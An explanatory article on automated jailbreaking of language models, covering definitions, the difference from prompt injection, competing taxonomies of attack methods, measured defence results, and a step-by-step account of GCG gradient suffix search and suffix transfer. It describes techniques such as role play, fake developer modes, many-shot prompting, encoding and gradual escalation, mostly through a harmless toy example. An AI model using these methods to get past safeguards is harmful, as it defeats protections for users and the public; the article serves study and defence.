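# Automated jailbreaking of language models: methods, classification and comparison

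## What is a jailbreak, and what does it mean to automate one?

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model comply with a request it was trained to refuse for safety reasons. People wrote the first widely circulated jailbreaks by hand and shared them on forums. Automated jailbreaking uses a program to search for such inputs. The program may be a short script that scrambles letters or a second language model that drafts a request and revises it after each refusal. AI companies and outside researchers use these programs to test models, and people who want the prohibited output can use them too.

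### How a language model comes to refuse

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) write this probability as p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given all the tokens before it. For example, if a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after some question, and then gives a full stop a probability of 0.8, the two tokens together have a probability of 0.72.

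To produce a reply, software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It can always pick the most likely token (greedy decoding), or it can draw one at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often random drawing picks unlikely tokens. With random drawing, the model can refuse a request on one try and answer the same request on the next.

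Developers first train a language model to predict the next token across a large body of internet text. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes two usual next steps. The developer trains the model further on a smaller set of ideal answers, then uses reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this second step, people compare replies, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model learns to produce replies that score well. Safety training is the part of this process that teaches the model to refuse prohibited requests. It changes which continuations are likely, but a model that refuses a request may still have everything it needs to answer it. Zou and colleagues described this kind of alignment as after-the-fact repair of models already capable of harmful output.

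A chatbot also receives text that its users normally don't see. The company that runs it puts a system prompt before the conversation, which describes the assistant's job and often sets some rules, and adds markers that show who is speaking. The model receives the system prompt, markers and conversation as one sequence of tokens, and the user controls only part of it. There are no separate channels for instructions and for text that the model should only read. NIST traces many security problems in language-model applications to this lack of separation and compares it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

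### Safeguards outside the model

Safety training changes the model's weights. Developers often also add safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that screen the main model's inputs or outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an Anthropic system in which one classifier read the prompt and another read the reply as the model produced it.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that an attacker could exploit that division by scattering a request across harmless-looking fragments, or by having the model answer in a code of innocent words, so that neither prompt nor reply looked suspicious alone. The paper's remedy was an exchange classifier, which assesses each reply together with its prompt. To save computing, the final system works in two stages. A linear probe, a very small classifier that uses the model's activations (the numbers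 the network computes internally while processing an input), checks every exchange. A classifier that needs more computing, combined with a probe, then examines only the exchanges that the first stage flags. In a shadow deployment, which scored real traffic without acting on it, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for the 2025 version.

When the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 flag a biology question, the system switches to a less capable model instead of refusing. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut these switches by about 85% in the company's tests. Developers can also use different safeguards with the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as configurations of one model, where Fable has additional safeguards for biology and cybersecurity.

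An attacker who gets past the model's refusal may therefore still face a classifier, and people disagree about how much of this protection a jailbreak has to defeat. In June 2026, SecurityWeek reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had published screenshots of Fable 5 giving useful information on sensitive topics. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that this was not a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and provide meaningful assistance.

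### What counts as a jailbreak, and what does not

Published definitions differ on whether a jailbreak must succeed and on which safeguards it bypasses. *Claudini* (2026), a study of automated attacks, defines jailbreaks by their effect, which is to get past safety training and draw out content the model would otherwise refuse to produce. NIST counts any direct prompting attack *intended* to circumvent restrictions on the output, so a failed attempt is still a jailbreak. In a 2026 post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic describes jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards, which is broad enough to include bypassing the classifiers. Effect is the more useful criterion for measurement. It also requires a comparison with the plain request, because the special wording has no effect if the model would have answered anyway.

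Cunningham and colleagues use "universal jailbreak" to mean a strategy that consistently gets past safeguards on most target questions in a domain. Developers worry about it more than about a single lucky success because an attacker can reuse it.

Prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaking, though people often confuse the terms. The programmer Simon Willison, who popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022, distinguished the two in a 2024 post, *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. A jailbreak targets a model's safety filters, while prompt injection targets an application that combines a developer's trusted instructions with text from somebody else. In Willison's example, a stranger emails a request for the latest sales figures to someone whose AI assistant can access their email, and the assistant treats the request as an instruction and forwards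 the figures. The model wasn't trained to refuse to forward sales figures, and the victim is the user, who in a jailbreak is normally the attacker.

Prompt injection can happen without an attacker. Willison also documented a chatbot that answered a question about the meaning of life as a witty gerbil. Its search had retrieved software release notes that included an example with an instruction for a model to pretend to be a gerbil.

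NIST defines *indirect* prompt injection as hiding instructions in outside material, and *direct* prompt injection as a user's own text competing with higher-trust instructions such as the system prompt. Direct injection overlaps with jailbreaking when a company puts its safety rules in the system prompt, because overriding the prompt then removes those rules.

Someone who can change a model's weights doesn't need a special input to get past its refusals. In what NIST calls fine-tuning circumvention, the attacker trains the model further, through a public fine-tuning service or on openly released weights, until it stops refusing. A jailbreak leaves the weights unchanged, so it can work on a model that somebody else is running.

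### Prompt, attack, method, framework

People use "jailbreak" to mean a single text, the rule that produced it, or the program that found the rule. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set out a notation that distinguishes the three. As a harmless example, suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse to name capital cities.

A prompt is a single text. For example, "What is the capital of France?" is a base prompt P, which the toy model declines to answer. An attack is a rule τ that turns any base prompt into a new prompt, P′ = τ(P). Writing the question entirely in upper-case letters is an attack, and the same rule can be applied to a question about Peru. Leaving the question unchanged is also an attack, called the identity attack, and serves as a baseline. The jailbreaks people post online are often the fixed part of an attack, to which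 readers add their own requests.

A method 𝒯 is a procedure that takes a model L₀ to practise on, a set of requests D₀ and a judge J₀ that scores the replies, and returns a set of attacks {τ₁, τ₂, …}. For the toy model, a method might try a thousand ways of respelling questions about capitals and keep those that drew an answer. Chouldechova and colleagues call it a direct attack when the practice model L₀ is also the target model L, and a transfer attack when the two models differ. The practice requests and judge may also differ from those in the final test. A single run can yield many attacks. For example, a gradient search of 500 steps produces up to 500 different strings to append to a request, and each string defines an attack.

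A framework is software that runs methods, target models and judges together. *Claudini* has something close to one, with a library of more than 30 published methods and a script that evaluates each under a fixed compute budget and places it on a leaderboard. Such software is useful mostly because it lets researchers change the method while holding everything else constant.

Jailbreaking can be automated to different degrees. A script that pastes requests into a template somebody else wrote automates the use of an attack. Researchers usually use "automated" to describe a method that discovers attacks itself. A program can also write such a method.

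### What the attacker can see

The available methods depend on the attacker's access. With white-box access, the attacker can read the model's weights and gradients. NIST's stricter definition also includes knowledge of the training data. A gradient shows how a chosen quantity, such as the probability of a particular reply, would change if the input changed slightly, which helps the attacker choose which substitutions to try. With black-box access, the attacker sends text and sees only the replies.

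Grey-box access covers everything between white-box and black-box access. In one of NIST's examples, the attacker knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. Some public interfaces return token probabilities along with the text or let the user adjust the temperature, and an attacker can use either.

NIST justifies white-box jailbreaks as a way to test a system against the worst case, although anyone who holds the weights could try to train the refusals away and so may not need a jailbreak. White-box jailbreaks also matter for closed models, because a jailbreak found on an open model sometimes transfers to one whose weights the attacker has never seen.

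### The judge and the attack success rate

The judge decides whether a reply counts as a success. In the notation of Chouldechova and colleagues, it is a function J(R; P) that takes the reply R and the base prompt P and returns 1 or 0. The judge may be a person, a rule that checks for certain words, or a language model with grading instructions. It needs the base prompt because an attack that suppresses the refusal can also garble the request. Given a badly scrambled question about the capital of France, the toy model might produce a paragraph about cheese. A rule that only looks for refusal phrases would wrongly count that as a success because it doesn't check whether the reply names the capital.

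The attack success rate (ASR) is the average of these verdicts over n base prompts:

ASR = (1/n) × [ J(L(τ(P₁)); P₁) + … + J(L(τ(Pₙ)); Pₙ) ]

Here L(τ(P₁)) is the target model's reply to the first prompt after the attack has altered it. Suppose the test asks for the capitals of ten countries. If the model names one capital correctly when asked the plain questions and four when asked the upper-case versions, the baseline is 0.1 and the ASR is 0.4. Both figures use one reply per question. A tester who took fifty replies per question, and counted a question as a success if any of them named the capital, could report higher numbers for the same attack. This is one reason researchers dispute comparisons between published rates.

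### From hand-written prompts to agents

The loop of attacker, target and judge is older than ChatGPT. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used one language model to write questions, a chatbot to answer them, and a classifier to mark the offensive answers. The chatbot ran on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Of half a million questions, 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive replies. When the researchers trained the question-writer by reinforcement learning, the rate passed 40%, but the questions had become repetitive, with 78% containing the word "invisible". These were not jailbreaks in the strict sense, because the chatbot had no training to refuse and only a written prompt steered it.

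Hand-written jailbreaks spread after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord, websites and in open datasets up to December 2023, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, about 1.5 times the length of ordinary prompts, and came from 803 accounts, 28 of which kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. Five of them reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.95 on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. After an update in November 2023, the ASR of about 71% of the prompts fell below 0.1. But when Shen and colleagues changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, which a program can also do, their ASR rose from 0.477 to 0.857.

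Automatic searches for jailbreaks had limited success until 2023, when Zou and colleagues used gradients to find adversarial suffixes that worked reliably. These suffixes are strings, often unreadable, that an attacker appends to a request. Other researchers used language models to write jailbreaks in ordinary prose and revise them after each failure. In *Claudini*, from March 2026, AI agents write and test the search algorithms that find the suffixes.

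## How are jailbreak methods classified?

*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 200 jailbreak attacks had been published by 2025. Several groups of researchers have tried to classify them, but their schemes disagree, mostly because they use different criteria. Some classify attacks by how a program finds the prompt, others by what the prompt's text does or by the model weakness it exploits.

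### The hand-made kinds

Automated systems borrow heavily from jailbreaks that people wrote by hand. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) catalogued these for a red-teaming exercise, an organised attempt to make a model misbehave. In the exercise, 48 master's students in Rome attacked Minerva, a small model trained on Italian and English. The researchers collected 1,364 conversations and labelled each with the techniques it contained. The toy model that refuses to name capital cities can illustrate the main techniques.

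In role play, the user asks the model to act as a character who would answer, which for the toy model might be a tour guide. The user can also put the request inside a story, a joke or a supposed research project, so that answering looks like part of a harmless task. Giarrusso and colleagues group these as impersonation and fictional scenarios. The students used this family in 696 conversations (51%).

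A user may claim authority by telling the model that it is running in a developer mode with no restrictions, which Giarrusso and colleagues call privilege escalation. A user may also cite an expert who supposedly approves of the request, which they count as persuasion. The model usually cannot check either claim.

A user can also split a request into parts. The toy model might receive the fragments "Fra" and "nce" separately, with an instruction to join them and name that country's capital, so that the country's name never appears whole. Gradual escalation instead spreads the request over a conversation, starting with harmless questions about French geography and moving towards the forbidden one.

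In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills the prompt with a long series of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with requests it should refuse, and puts the real request at the end. The method relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. For the toy model, the prompt could contain a hundred exchanges in which an assistant names the capitals of other countries, followed by the question about France.

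Giarrusso and colleagues group many-shot jailbreaking and gradual escalation in a family they call data poisoning. The name is confusing because "data poisoning" usually means tampering with training data, and here only the conversation changes. This family had the highest success rate of the seven families in the exercise, at 17.2%, compared with 6.4% for conversations in which students simply asked. The students chose their own techniques and had different tasks, so these rates aren't a reliable way to rank the techniques.

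AutoDAN, GPTFuzz and LAA, three of the 17 methods that Chu and colleagues tested, each start with a hand-written jailbreak and search for a better version of it. Other automated methods have a language model rewrite the request using a list of persuasion techniques.

### What the schemes sort by

Chu and colleagues begin with whether a method changes the request at all. One of their six kinds leaves the request alone and varies the settings that control how the model samples its reply. The other five differ in where the new prompt comes from:

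- **Human-based:** people wrote the jailbreak and shared it online.
- **Obfuscation-based:** the method disguises the request, for example by translating it into Zulu or writing it in Base64, a standard code that represents data as letters and digits.
- **Heuristic-based:** a search mutates existing jailbreaks and keeps the better ones.
- **Feedback-based:** the method revises the prompt in response to a signal, such as a gradient or a judge's score.
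- **Fine-tuning-based:** a specially trained attacker model writes the prompt.

The survey *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods into seven types by their dominant mechanism. Logprob-based methods use token probabilities or gradients to choose inputs. LLM-based methods have another language model write the prompt, and multi-round methods use several turns of conversation. Shuffle-based methods reorder or lightly damage the text, while template-based methods mutate complete prompts. Strategy-based methods rely on a manipulation that a person designed, and flaw-based methods exploit a specific weakness, such as poor handling of some languages. These types can overlap, since a language model can carry out a strategy that a person designed.

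*SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a separate survey since extended to papers from 2026, draws on 272 studies to build linked taxonomies of attacks, defences and vulnerabilities. It gives each method every label that fits, rather than only one. Its attack taxonomy first separates black-box from white-box access. Black-box attacks may modify the prompt, optimise it by trial and error, use another language model, work over several turns or exploit a known weakness in the model or system. White-box attacks include gradient search and changes to the model's weights, although weight changes are not jailbreaks if a jailbreak is defined as an input.

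The defence taxonomy divides defences into detection, which flags a suspicious input, output or internal state, and mitigation, which changes the input, the model or the reply. The vulnerability taxonomy lists nine conditions that attacks exploit, including susceptibility to role play, reliance on examples in the prompt and excessive deference to the user's instructions. Hong and colleagues link the taxonomies to suggest where a defence that works on one family of attacks might fail on another. They add that the labels alone don't establish why an attack works.

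Giarrusso and colleagues classify jailbreaks by what the text does. Besides the four families already described, they list encoding and obfuscation, cognitive overload (burying the request in distractions or a complicated task) and goal conflict. Goal conflict pits the model's training to refuse against something else it has learned to do, for instance by requiring the reply to open with a particular phrase.

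In *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, Zhou, Sun and Meng sort 43 methods by the weakness each exploits and when in the model's life cycle that weakness arises. Two weaknesses come from training. Out-of-distribution attacks use inputs rare in the training data, such as uncommon languages or words drawn in ASCII art. Implicit-pattern attacks use human habits common in that data, such as role-playing or deferring to an expert.

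The other two weaknesses arise while the model is running. Prefix dependency comes from the way a model writes one token at a time and normally can't go back, so an agreeable opening makes it more likely to comply. Attention dilution draws the model's processing away from the harmful part of a prompt. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, uses attention weights to determine how much each token influences the result. Zhou and colleagues define a dilution factor:

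D = (length of altered prompt ÷ length of original request) × (attention on distracting text ÷ attention on harmful text)

Suppose an attacker expands a 10-token request to 1,000 tokens, and the harmful text then receives a tenth of the attention while the distracting text receives the rest. The length ratio is 100 and the attention ratio is 9, so their product, D, is 900. Many-shot jailbreaking mostly raises the length ratio, and a distracting task mostly raises the attention ratio.

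The formula serves as a definition, but the three researchers classified methods from their descriptions rather than by measuring D. Each researcher labelled every method independently, and then they settled their disagreements. They acknowledge that current tools can't measure some of the quantities in their definitions.

### Five methods in five schemes

The table shows these differences for particular methods. GCG (Zou et al., 2023) uses gradients to search for suffixes. In PAIR, an attacker model generates a prompt and revises it based on the target's reply. CipherChat writes the request in a cipher, "Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompts give the model an unrestricted persona, and Crescendo escalates over several turns. Where a survey covers only a similar method, the table names that method in brackets.

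| | Hong and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Chu and colleagues | Giarrusso and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gradient suffix (GCG)** | Suffix manipulation; gradient-based optimisation | Logprob | Feedback | Outside the seven families | Prefix dependency (main); implicit pattern |
| **Attacker-model dialogue (PAIR)** | LLM-generated attack; multi-agent collaboration | LLM | Feedback | Depends on the prompt it writes | Implicit pattern (main); attention dilution |
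| **Encoding (CipherChat)** | Obfuscation and encoding; behavioural vulnerability (CodeChameleon) | Flaw | Obfuscation (Base64) | Encoding and obfuscation | Out-of-distribution (main); attention dilution |
| **Persona prompt (DAN)** | Intent concealment; behavioural vulnerability (DeepInception) | Strategy | Human (AIM) | Impersonation; goal conflict | Implicit pattern (main); attention dilution (Persona Modulation) |
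| **Gradual escalation (Crescendo)** | Gradual escalation | Multi-round | Not covered | Data poisoning | Not covered |

Chu and colleagues put GCG and PAIR in the same category because both improve a prompt in response to feedback. A scheme based on the text of the prompts, rather than the search method, would separate them, because GCG usually produces gibberish and PAIR produces ordinary prose.

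Much of the disagreement arises because some schemes classify prompts, while others classify attacks or methods. GCG and PAIR are methods, Base64 encoding is an attack, and a DAN text is a prompt. Giarrusso and colleagues label conversations, so one run of PAIR might fall under role play and the next under appeal to authority. They mention optimised trigger strings within the encoding family, but when a student relied mainly on one, they recorded the attempt separately as an "automatic attack".

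Papers can classify the same method differently. DeepInception prompts a model to write a story with further stories nested inside it. Xu and colleagues list it as multi-round, although Hong and colleagues ran it as one fixed prompt. Zhou and colleagues also list it as a single query, with attention dilution as its weakness.

### One label or several

Xu and colleagues gave each jailbreak method a single label, for clarity and to limit overlap. The category counts therefore add up to the total number of methods, and a tester can choose an example from each category without counting any method twice. However, someone has to decide which mechanism is dominant in each method, and that decision can change the findings.

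ReNeLLM has a language model reword a request and place it inside a harmless-looking task. Xu and colleagues classify it as a strategy-based attack. It had the highest average success rate of the 13 attacks they tested, which contributed to their conclusion that strategy-based and multi-round attacks are the most effective. Hong and colleagues classify it as an LLM-assisted attack. Removing a single method from Hong and colleagues' measurements reversed some categories' leads over the rest.

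Jailbreaks often combine methods, and giving a conversation multiple labels records the combination. Most conversations in the Rome exercise received several labels. DAN prompts, which mix fiction with goal conflict, succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations (32%), compared with 15% for the impersonation family overall and 12% for goal conflict. The difference is uncertain with only 22 cases, but it would not have been visible if DAN prompts had been classified under a single heading.

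The drawback is that a label can be applied to so many methods that it distinguishes very little. Hong and colleagues assign the vulnerability "conditional compliance" to 10 of the 20 attacks they tested. They define it as unsafe output that appears only under specific conditions, which would fit almost any jailbreak. Zhou and colleagues apply the implicit-pattern label to 34 of the 43 methods in their survey, including GCG, whose strings don't resemble any human habit.

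Zhou and colleagues also group each method under one main weakness while keeping its other labels, which seems the better arrangement. The main label is enough for counting, and the full set can help explain why two methods in the same group behave differently. Many-shot jailbreaking, for example, has labels for three of the four weaknesses, but its main group, out-of-distribution attacks, does not reflect its use of a long list of examples.

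### Using categories to plan tests

The simplest way to use a classification is as a checklist. Half of the Rome conversations used impersonation and only 7% used privilege escalation, so a developer who relied on those students would have learned much less about privilege escalation than about impersonation. A checklist can also expose gaps in research. For example, Hong and colleagues' classification includes multi-turn attacks, but their testing software supports only single-turn ones.

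A tester who tries one method from each category assumes that it represents the rest of that category. Hong and colleagues found one pattern that supports this assumption. When an attack encoded or split up a request, the small open models they tested often failed to carry out the task, even when they had answered the plain request. The pattern held whichever single method they left out. The category therefore helped predict failures of comprehension, which a tester might otherwise mistake for good safety training.

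### Using categories to detect jailbreaks

Categories can also serve as labels for training a detector. Giarrusso and colleagues considered their dataset too small for that, so they tested whether describing the taxonomy in a prompt would help an existing model, GPT-5, recognise jailbreaks. GPT-5 read the user's messages from 91 conversations in which the jailbreak had succeeded, and had to name a technique or answer "benign" for each.

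GPT-5 detected 60 of the 91 conversations (65.9%) without the taxonomy and 71 (78.0%) with it. It caught 13 only with the taxonomy and 2 only without it, and missed 18 both times. If the taxonomy made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, assuming the conversations are independent.

However, the test contained no harmless conversations, so a detector that called everything a jailbreak would have scored 100%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a greater tendency to flag any conversation, which would also cause false alarms that the test could not measure. The researchers also did not try a prompt of similar length that described jailbreaks without sorting them into families, so the extra detail may have helped more than the categories did.

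A second test measured more directly whether the categories are useful. GPT-5 read each conversation up to the model's final reply and tried to identify the techniques that would make the model comply. With the taxonomy, its average recall, the share of the correct labels it found, rose from 0.22 to 0.26 for the seven families and from 0.14 to 0.20 for the next level of detail. It still missed about three-quarters of the family labels. The taxonomy may be more useful as a reminder of what jailbreaks look like than as a set of labels a model can apply reliably.

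### Using categories to choose a defence

Zhou and colleagues claim that developers can work out what kind of defence to build once they know which weakness an attack exploits. They recommend safety training in more languages against out-of-distribution attacks, splitting long inputs against attention dilution, and checks during generation against prefix dependency. They base these pairings on their definitions and don't test them.

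Chu and colleagues tested attacks from different categories against the same defences, including a perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability, and Prompt-Guard, a small classifier from Meta that screens prompts. The success rates below are averages over nine models from 2024 or earlier, or over only the five open models for methods that need white-box access.

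| Method | Category | Starts from a hand-written jailbreak? | No defence | Perplexity filter | Prompt-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Human | It is one | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| LAA | Heuristic | Yes | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| MasterKey | Fine-tuning | Yes | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| AdvPrompter | Fine-tuning | No | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| GCG | Feedback | No | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| COLD | Feedback | No | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
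| PAIR | Feedback | No | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

Prompt-Guard stopped the methods that began with a hand-written jailbreak, which fall into three categories. Chu and colleagues explain that prompts derived from a few well-known originals resemble one another and are easy to recognise. Prompt-Guard stopped MasterKey but did little against AdvPrompter, which is in the same category. The perplexity filter stopped most GCG attacks but had no effect on the other two feedback-based methods in the table. Whether a method reuses known text and whether its output is readable predicted these results better than its category did.

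Jailbreak methods with the same weakness labels can respond differently to the same defence. Zhou and colleagues give GCG and COLD the same two weakness labels and describe both methods' prompts as perturbed rather than natural. Yet the perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate from 0.57 to 0.09 and left COLD's at 0.45.

Tests by Xu and colleagues also found that attacks of the same type can respond differently to the same defence. They measured how much each defence reduced an attack's success rate, where 100% means that the attack never worked again. One defence, Hidden State Guard, examines the model's activations and blocks suspicious prompts before the model replies. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, it reduced the success rate of one flaw-based attack, CipherChat, by 100%, but that of another, MultiJail, which translates requests into other languages, by only 20%. However, LlamaGuard,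 another safety classifier from Meta, reduced the success rates of both shuffle-based attacks by at least 95% on both models tested.

The target model can matter as much as the type of attack. CircuitBreaker, a defence that retrains the model, reduced the success of DrAttack by 23% on Mistral and 97% on Llama 3, but reduced the success of CodeAttacker, which is also strategy-based, by 80% on Mistral and 29% on Llama 3. Most types in this test had only one or two members, so it is harder to establish that a type predicts a defence's success than that it doesn't. For instance, ActorBreaker was among the attacks that Hidden State Guard handled worst, with reductions of 32% and 46%. It was the only multi-round attack in the test, so the result could reflect either the use of multiple rounds or something specific to ActorBreaker.

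## How does gradient search find a jailbreak, and can AI agents improve the search?

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a suffix of filler, such as a row of exclamation marks, to the user's request. It then searches for a jailbreak by repeatedly changing single tokens in the suffix, leaving the request unchanged. At each step, the program uses the target model's gradients to pick promising swaps, tries a few hundred of them and keeps the best. After several hundred steps, the model may answer a request it refused before.

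### The target phrase and the loss

The search needs a way to measure whether a change helped. GCG uses the probability that the model begins its reply with a chosen phrase. For the toy model that refuses to name capital cities, the request might be "What is the capital of France?" and the target phrase might be "Sure, the capital of France is". The attacker doesn't specify the rest of the reply, because a model that has begun by agreeing will usually go on to answer.

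Zou and colleagues considered two other targets, a complete answer and the single word "Sure". A complete answer would be too specific, because many answers are acceptable and the model may assign the chosen one a low probability. It would also suit only one request. "Sure" would be too loose, because a suffix could produce it by changing the subject, for example by asking for a joke. Repeating the request in the target phrase ties the reply to the request.

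The token-forcing loss is the negative logarithm of the target phrase's probability:

L(x₁, …, xₙ) = −log p(x\*ₙ₊₁, …, x\*ₙ₊ₕ | x₁, …, xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are all the tokens the model receives, including the suffix, and the starred tokens are the h tokens of the target phrase. A loss of zero would mean the model was certain to produce the phrase.

Suppose the target begins with "Sure", a comma and "the", and the model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.01, 0.9 and 0.5. Their joint probability is 0.0045, so the loss (using natural logarithms) is 5.40. "Sure" alone accounts for 4.61 of that. If a change to the suffix raises the probability of "Sure" to 0.1 and leaves the others unchanged, the loss falls to 3.10.

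### How the gradient chooses swaps

An attacker who wants to fool an image classifier can change every pixel by a tiny amount in the direction given by the gradient. Text doesn't allow this, since there is no token a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". The attacker has to replace whole tokens, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token suffixes, too many to try. Even a single-token change allows 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 swaps, and testing them all would take 640,000 runs of the model for one step.

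The gradient provides a shortcut. The program represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list of 32,000 numbers with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. The model converts this list into an embedding, the set of numbers that the rest of the network processes. This conversion also works with fractions, so the program can calculate how the loss would change if another token's entry rose slightly above zero. One backward pass through the model calculates this for all 640,000 entries.

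The estimated change in loss from a swap is the new token's gradient minus the old token's. Suppose the current token has a gradient of 0.3, token A has −1.2 and token B has −0.8. The estimates are −1.5 for A and −1.1 for B, so A looks better. But they assume that the loss changes in a straight line between tokens, which is rarely true. When the program tests both swaps on a suffix with a loss of 5.40, A might raise the loss to 5.62 and B might lower it to 3.10. GCG therefore uses gradients only to shortlist swaps for testing.

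With the settings in the original experiments, each step works as follows:

1. The program runs the model on the current prompt and computes the gradients for all 20 suffix positions.
2. At each position it keeps the 256 tokens with the most negative gradients, which leaves 20 × 256 = 5,120 swaps.
3. It draws 512 of these at random and runs the model on each altered prompt to find its true loss.
4. It makes the swap with the lowest loss and starts again.

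The published algorithm makes the best swap in the batch even if that swap raises the loss. A run of 500 steps tests 256,000 candidates.

GCG is a small modification of AutoPrompt, a 2020 method that tests swaps at only one position per step. GCG tests swaps across all positions. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of tests per step and measured how often each made a model output an exact string. On Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, GCG succeeded for 88% of strings and AutoPrompt for 25%. On Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG succeeded for 57% and AutoPrompt for 3%.

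### How often plain GCG works

With a separate suffix for each ordinary prohibited request, GCG succeeded 99% of the time on Vicuna and 56% on Llama 2. Later results vary widely. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported success rates, as judged by GPT-4o, of 62.6% on a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, 39.9% on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 4.0% on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. A simpler check for refusal phrases gave 93.3% and 68.7% for the Qwen and Llama models.

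Tan and colleagues suggest that larger models are harder to attack because their loss is a more complicated function of the input. But their three models also come from three developers with different safety training, and they used only 200 steps with 100 candidates each. Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, ran GCG for 150 steps and succeeded on 28% of requests for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, they succeeded on 44% and 54% of requests in two sets. The judges differ, but size probably isn't the main explanation, since the 7-billion-parameter model was jailbroken more often than a 1-billion-parameter one.

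GCG also takes a lot of computation. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), where the forbidden output was the word "purple", finding each string took an average of 12 hours on one A100, a data-centre GPU. Attacks on models with extra training to resist them required longer suffixes and more steps.

### One suffix for many requests

A suffix optimised for one request often works on others too. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) describes a test of 1,200 such suffixes on a small Gemma model, in which most worked on at least 2% of 741 requests.

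Zou and colleagues deliberately made universal suffixes. Each request keeps its own target phrase, but all requests share one suffix, and the program sums their losses. It also limits the size of each request's gradient so that one difficult request can't dominate the choice of swaps. The search starts with one request and adds the next only once the suffix works on all the current ones, which gave better results than starting with the full set.

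After a search on 25 requests, the shared suffix succeeded on 98% of 100 new requests for Vicuna and 84% for Llama 2. On Llama 2, it succeeded on 88% of the 25 requests used in the search, while suffixes made separately for each request succeeded on 56% of theirs. Optimizing for many target phrases at once may steer the search away from strings that raise the probability of one phrase without getting an answer.

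If two models divide text into the same tokens, the program can also add their gradients and look for a suffix that works on both. Zou and colleagues did this with two sizes of Vicuna, and in one run also two sizes of Guanaco, another open chatbot. They then tried the resulting suffixes on commercial models of the time, whose weights they couldn't see. The table gives success rates on 388 requests.

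| Target model (2023) | Request alone | Best single suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

One of the four suffixes in the last column was the other three joined together. The PaLM 2 figures are also inflated, because the researchers sampled eight replies per prompt and counted a success if any complied. Even so, the gap between the first two columns is large for every model except Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suggest that the suffixes did well on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

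### How reliable is transfer?

These results led many people to think that GCG suffixes work on any model. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested this on 13 open models. It measured how much a suffix raised the success rate over the plain request, and judged success with a safety classifier instead of a list of refusal phrases.

Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer of suffixes to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. Among the open models, suffixes often transferred to those that had learned to refuse by imitating example answers. They mostly failed on models trained on preferences between replies, the approach behind reinforcement learning from human feedback. On three of these (Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and a Starling model), suffixes made with Zou and colleagues' best combinations of source models had no effect on average.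 Suffixes made on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 didn't work on the 13-billion version, or vice versa. Meade and colleagues accept that transferable suffixes may exist for these models, but argue that most GCG runs fail to find one.

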